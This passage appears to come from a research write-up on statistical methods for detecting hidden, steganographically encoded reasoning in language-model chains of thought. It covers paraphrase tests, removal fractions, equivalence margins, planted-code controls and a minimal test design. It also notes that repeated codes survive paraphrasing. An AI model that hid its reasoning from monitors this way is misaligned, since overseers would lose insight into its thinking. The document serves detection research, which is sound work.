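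How convincing a null result is also depends on how likely the dependency was before the test. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* implies that hidden step-by-step reasoning is less likely than hidden messages, but still possible.

### When losses are not proportional

A code that repeats its message many times can survive heavy damage. Suppose a summary repeats one bit in five headings, and the reader needs only one of them. A paraphraser that independently removes each copy with probability 0.8 removes all five only 33% of the time, so the reader loses about a third of its advantage. A bound that uses $r=0.8$ would multiply the measured loss by 1.25, but the correct factor is about 3.

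A long calculation can be more fragile. If the model needs ten coded digits and the paraphraser corrupts each with probability 0.2, at least one is wrong 89% of the time. Removing a fifth of the signal would destroy nearly all of its benefit, so multiplying the gap by five would be far too cautious. Encoded mathematics may be closer to this case, which would make Roger's result stronger than the calculation above suggests. However, a model could protect its digits by repeating them.

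Researchers can avoid part of this problem by defining the removal fraction as the share of the reader's advantage that disappears, as in the loan-summary estimates, rather than the share of words or copies that changed. Proportionality then holds by definition for the planted code, but researchers still have to assume that an unknown code would be about as robust as the planted one.

Roger also mentions that a small amount of readable reasoning might account for most of the 50-point benefit, with the rest adding little. If so, dividing 7 by 50 does not show that at most 14% of the reasoning is encoded. His main concern was whether a model could keep its reasoning secret, and a small effect on accuracy does not settle that.

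### Getting more from the same questions

Using the same questions in both arms makes a comparison more precise, because some questions are hard for both models and their difficulty cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s_{A}-s_{B})}{n}}$$

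Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores on a question and $n$ is the number of questions. Two models that are each independently right 80% of the time would differ on 32% of questions. If they differ on only 16%, the margin for 1,500 questions falls from 2.9 to about 2.0 points. Roger used the same questions for all his models and noted that his simple error estimate was therefore somewhat too large.

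Sampling several answers per question also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in the answers usually causes more error than the choice of questions, so pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller. With illustrative variances and 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. If the model answers immediately after a supplied chain of thought, its answer probabilities can replace repeated sampling. Miller advises against making the model's sampling less random to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

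Anthropic's 480 answers to 30 competition problems are weaker evidence about mathematics in general than answers to 480 different problems would be. Several paraphrases of one question have the same limitation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions when it estimates the error. Treating related answers as independent can make results look much too precise. In one reading test that Miller examined, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

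Retraining adds variation between training runs. If runs on the same data typically differ from their average accuracy by about one point, then with one run per arm, the margin of error on the difference between arms could not fall below about 2.8 points, however many questions the models answered. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) therefore treats each training run as one observation.

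### Testing for equivalence

A comparison can fail to reach statistical significance because there is no difference or because the test is too small. An equivalence test separates these cases by reversing the usual hypothesis. The researcher chooses a margin $\delta$ before the experiment, starts from the assumption that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least that large, and looks for evidence against it:

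$$H_0:\ |\Delta|\ge\delta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ |\Delta|<\delta$$

The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* recommends publishing that interval with the margin, so readers can see how the conclusion would change with a different margin.

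The margin for ruling out a hidden dependency depends on the removal fraction $r$. To rule out a dependency of 10 points, the 90% interval for the gap must lie within 8 points of zero if $r=0.8$, but within 2 points if $r=0.2$. In the example with 1,500 independent answers per arm, the interval extends 2.4 points either side of the estimate, so the test at $r=0.2$ would fail even if the observed gap were zero.

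If there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of passing requires about 430 answers per arm at $r=0.8$ and about 6,850 at $r=0.2$. The number needed grows with $1/r^2$, so improving the paraphraser may help more than adding questions.

### Controls for removal and damage

A planted code provides a positive control and an estimate of $r$. For a retraining test, researchers should measure $r$ with a new reader trained on the paraphrases, because that reader could learn a code that the paraphraser had only reversed, for example by swapping "employment" and "job".

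Researchers also need to know how much ordinary meaning the change destroys. If paraphrasing lowers accuracy by $m$ points on text without a code, the expected gap becomes

$$g=rD+m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{g-m}{r}$$

The damage $m$ can be negative, because a paraphraser may make a problem easier. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) checked the numbers in 400 paraphrased questions and found differences in 13, all of them equivalent quantities such as "10 years" for "a decade". But another paraphrase replaced a statement about having five pen pals and no longer writing to two with "the remaining 3", which does part of the calculation for the model. Such help could hide a loss caused by a broken code, and a check for changed facts might not catch it.

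It is hard to find text that certainly has no code. Liu and colleagues use the model as it was before it learned the planted fault as their healthy reference, but acknowledge that it might already have had other faults. The damage can also vary with the style of the text. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment, the aggressive paraphraser changed or lost content in 12% to 24% of summaries, depending on the code. A correction from one kind of text may therefore not fit another.

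A third control compares two batches of unaltered output from the same model. There is no real difference to find, so a test that often reports one has a fault in its scoring or its error estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on an earlier method that combined this check with paired comparisons, positive controls and equivalence margins fixed in advance.

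### A minimal design

A small paraphrase test could combine these controls as follows:

1. Choose questions on which reasoning helps a lot, and decide in advance what size of dependency to rule out, such as 10 points.
2. Plant several kinds of code in copies of the model, paraphrase their reasoning, and measure $r$ for each kind. If $r$ is close to zero for a kind of code that matters, change the paraphraser or exclude that kind from the conclusion.
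3. Paraphrase comparable text with no known code and measure the damage $m$.
4. Test the suspected model on the same questions with original and paraphrased reasoning, and compare two batches of unaltered reasoning as a check for false alarms.
5. Calculate $(g-m)/r$ with its 90% confidence interval, using the lowest $r$ among the codes the conclusion is meant to cover.

If the interval lies within 10 points of zero, the test has ruled out a dependency of that size for codes about as fragile as the planted ones. If it lies entirely above zero, the loss is larger than the measured damage explains, and a hidden dependency is a serious possibility. If neither condition holds, the test is inconclusive.

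Measuring the damage requires more answers, because the uncertainty in $m$ adds to the uncertainty in $g$. With $r=0.8$, 80% accuracy and independent answers, the number needed in each of four arms doubles from about 430 to 860. Pairing the questions would reduce this number, while uncertainty in $r$ would increase it. At $r=0.2$, the same design would need nearly 14,000 answers per arm. A retraining test would also need several training runs per arm, so it makes sense to measure the removal fraction before starting them.
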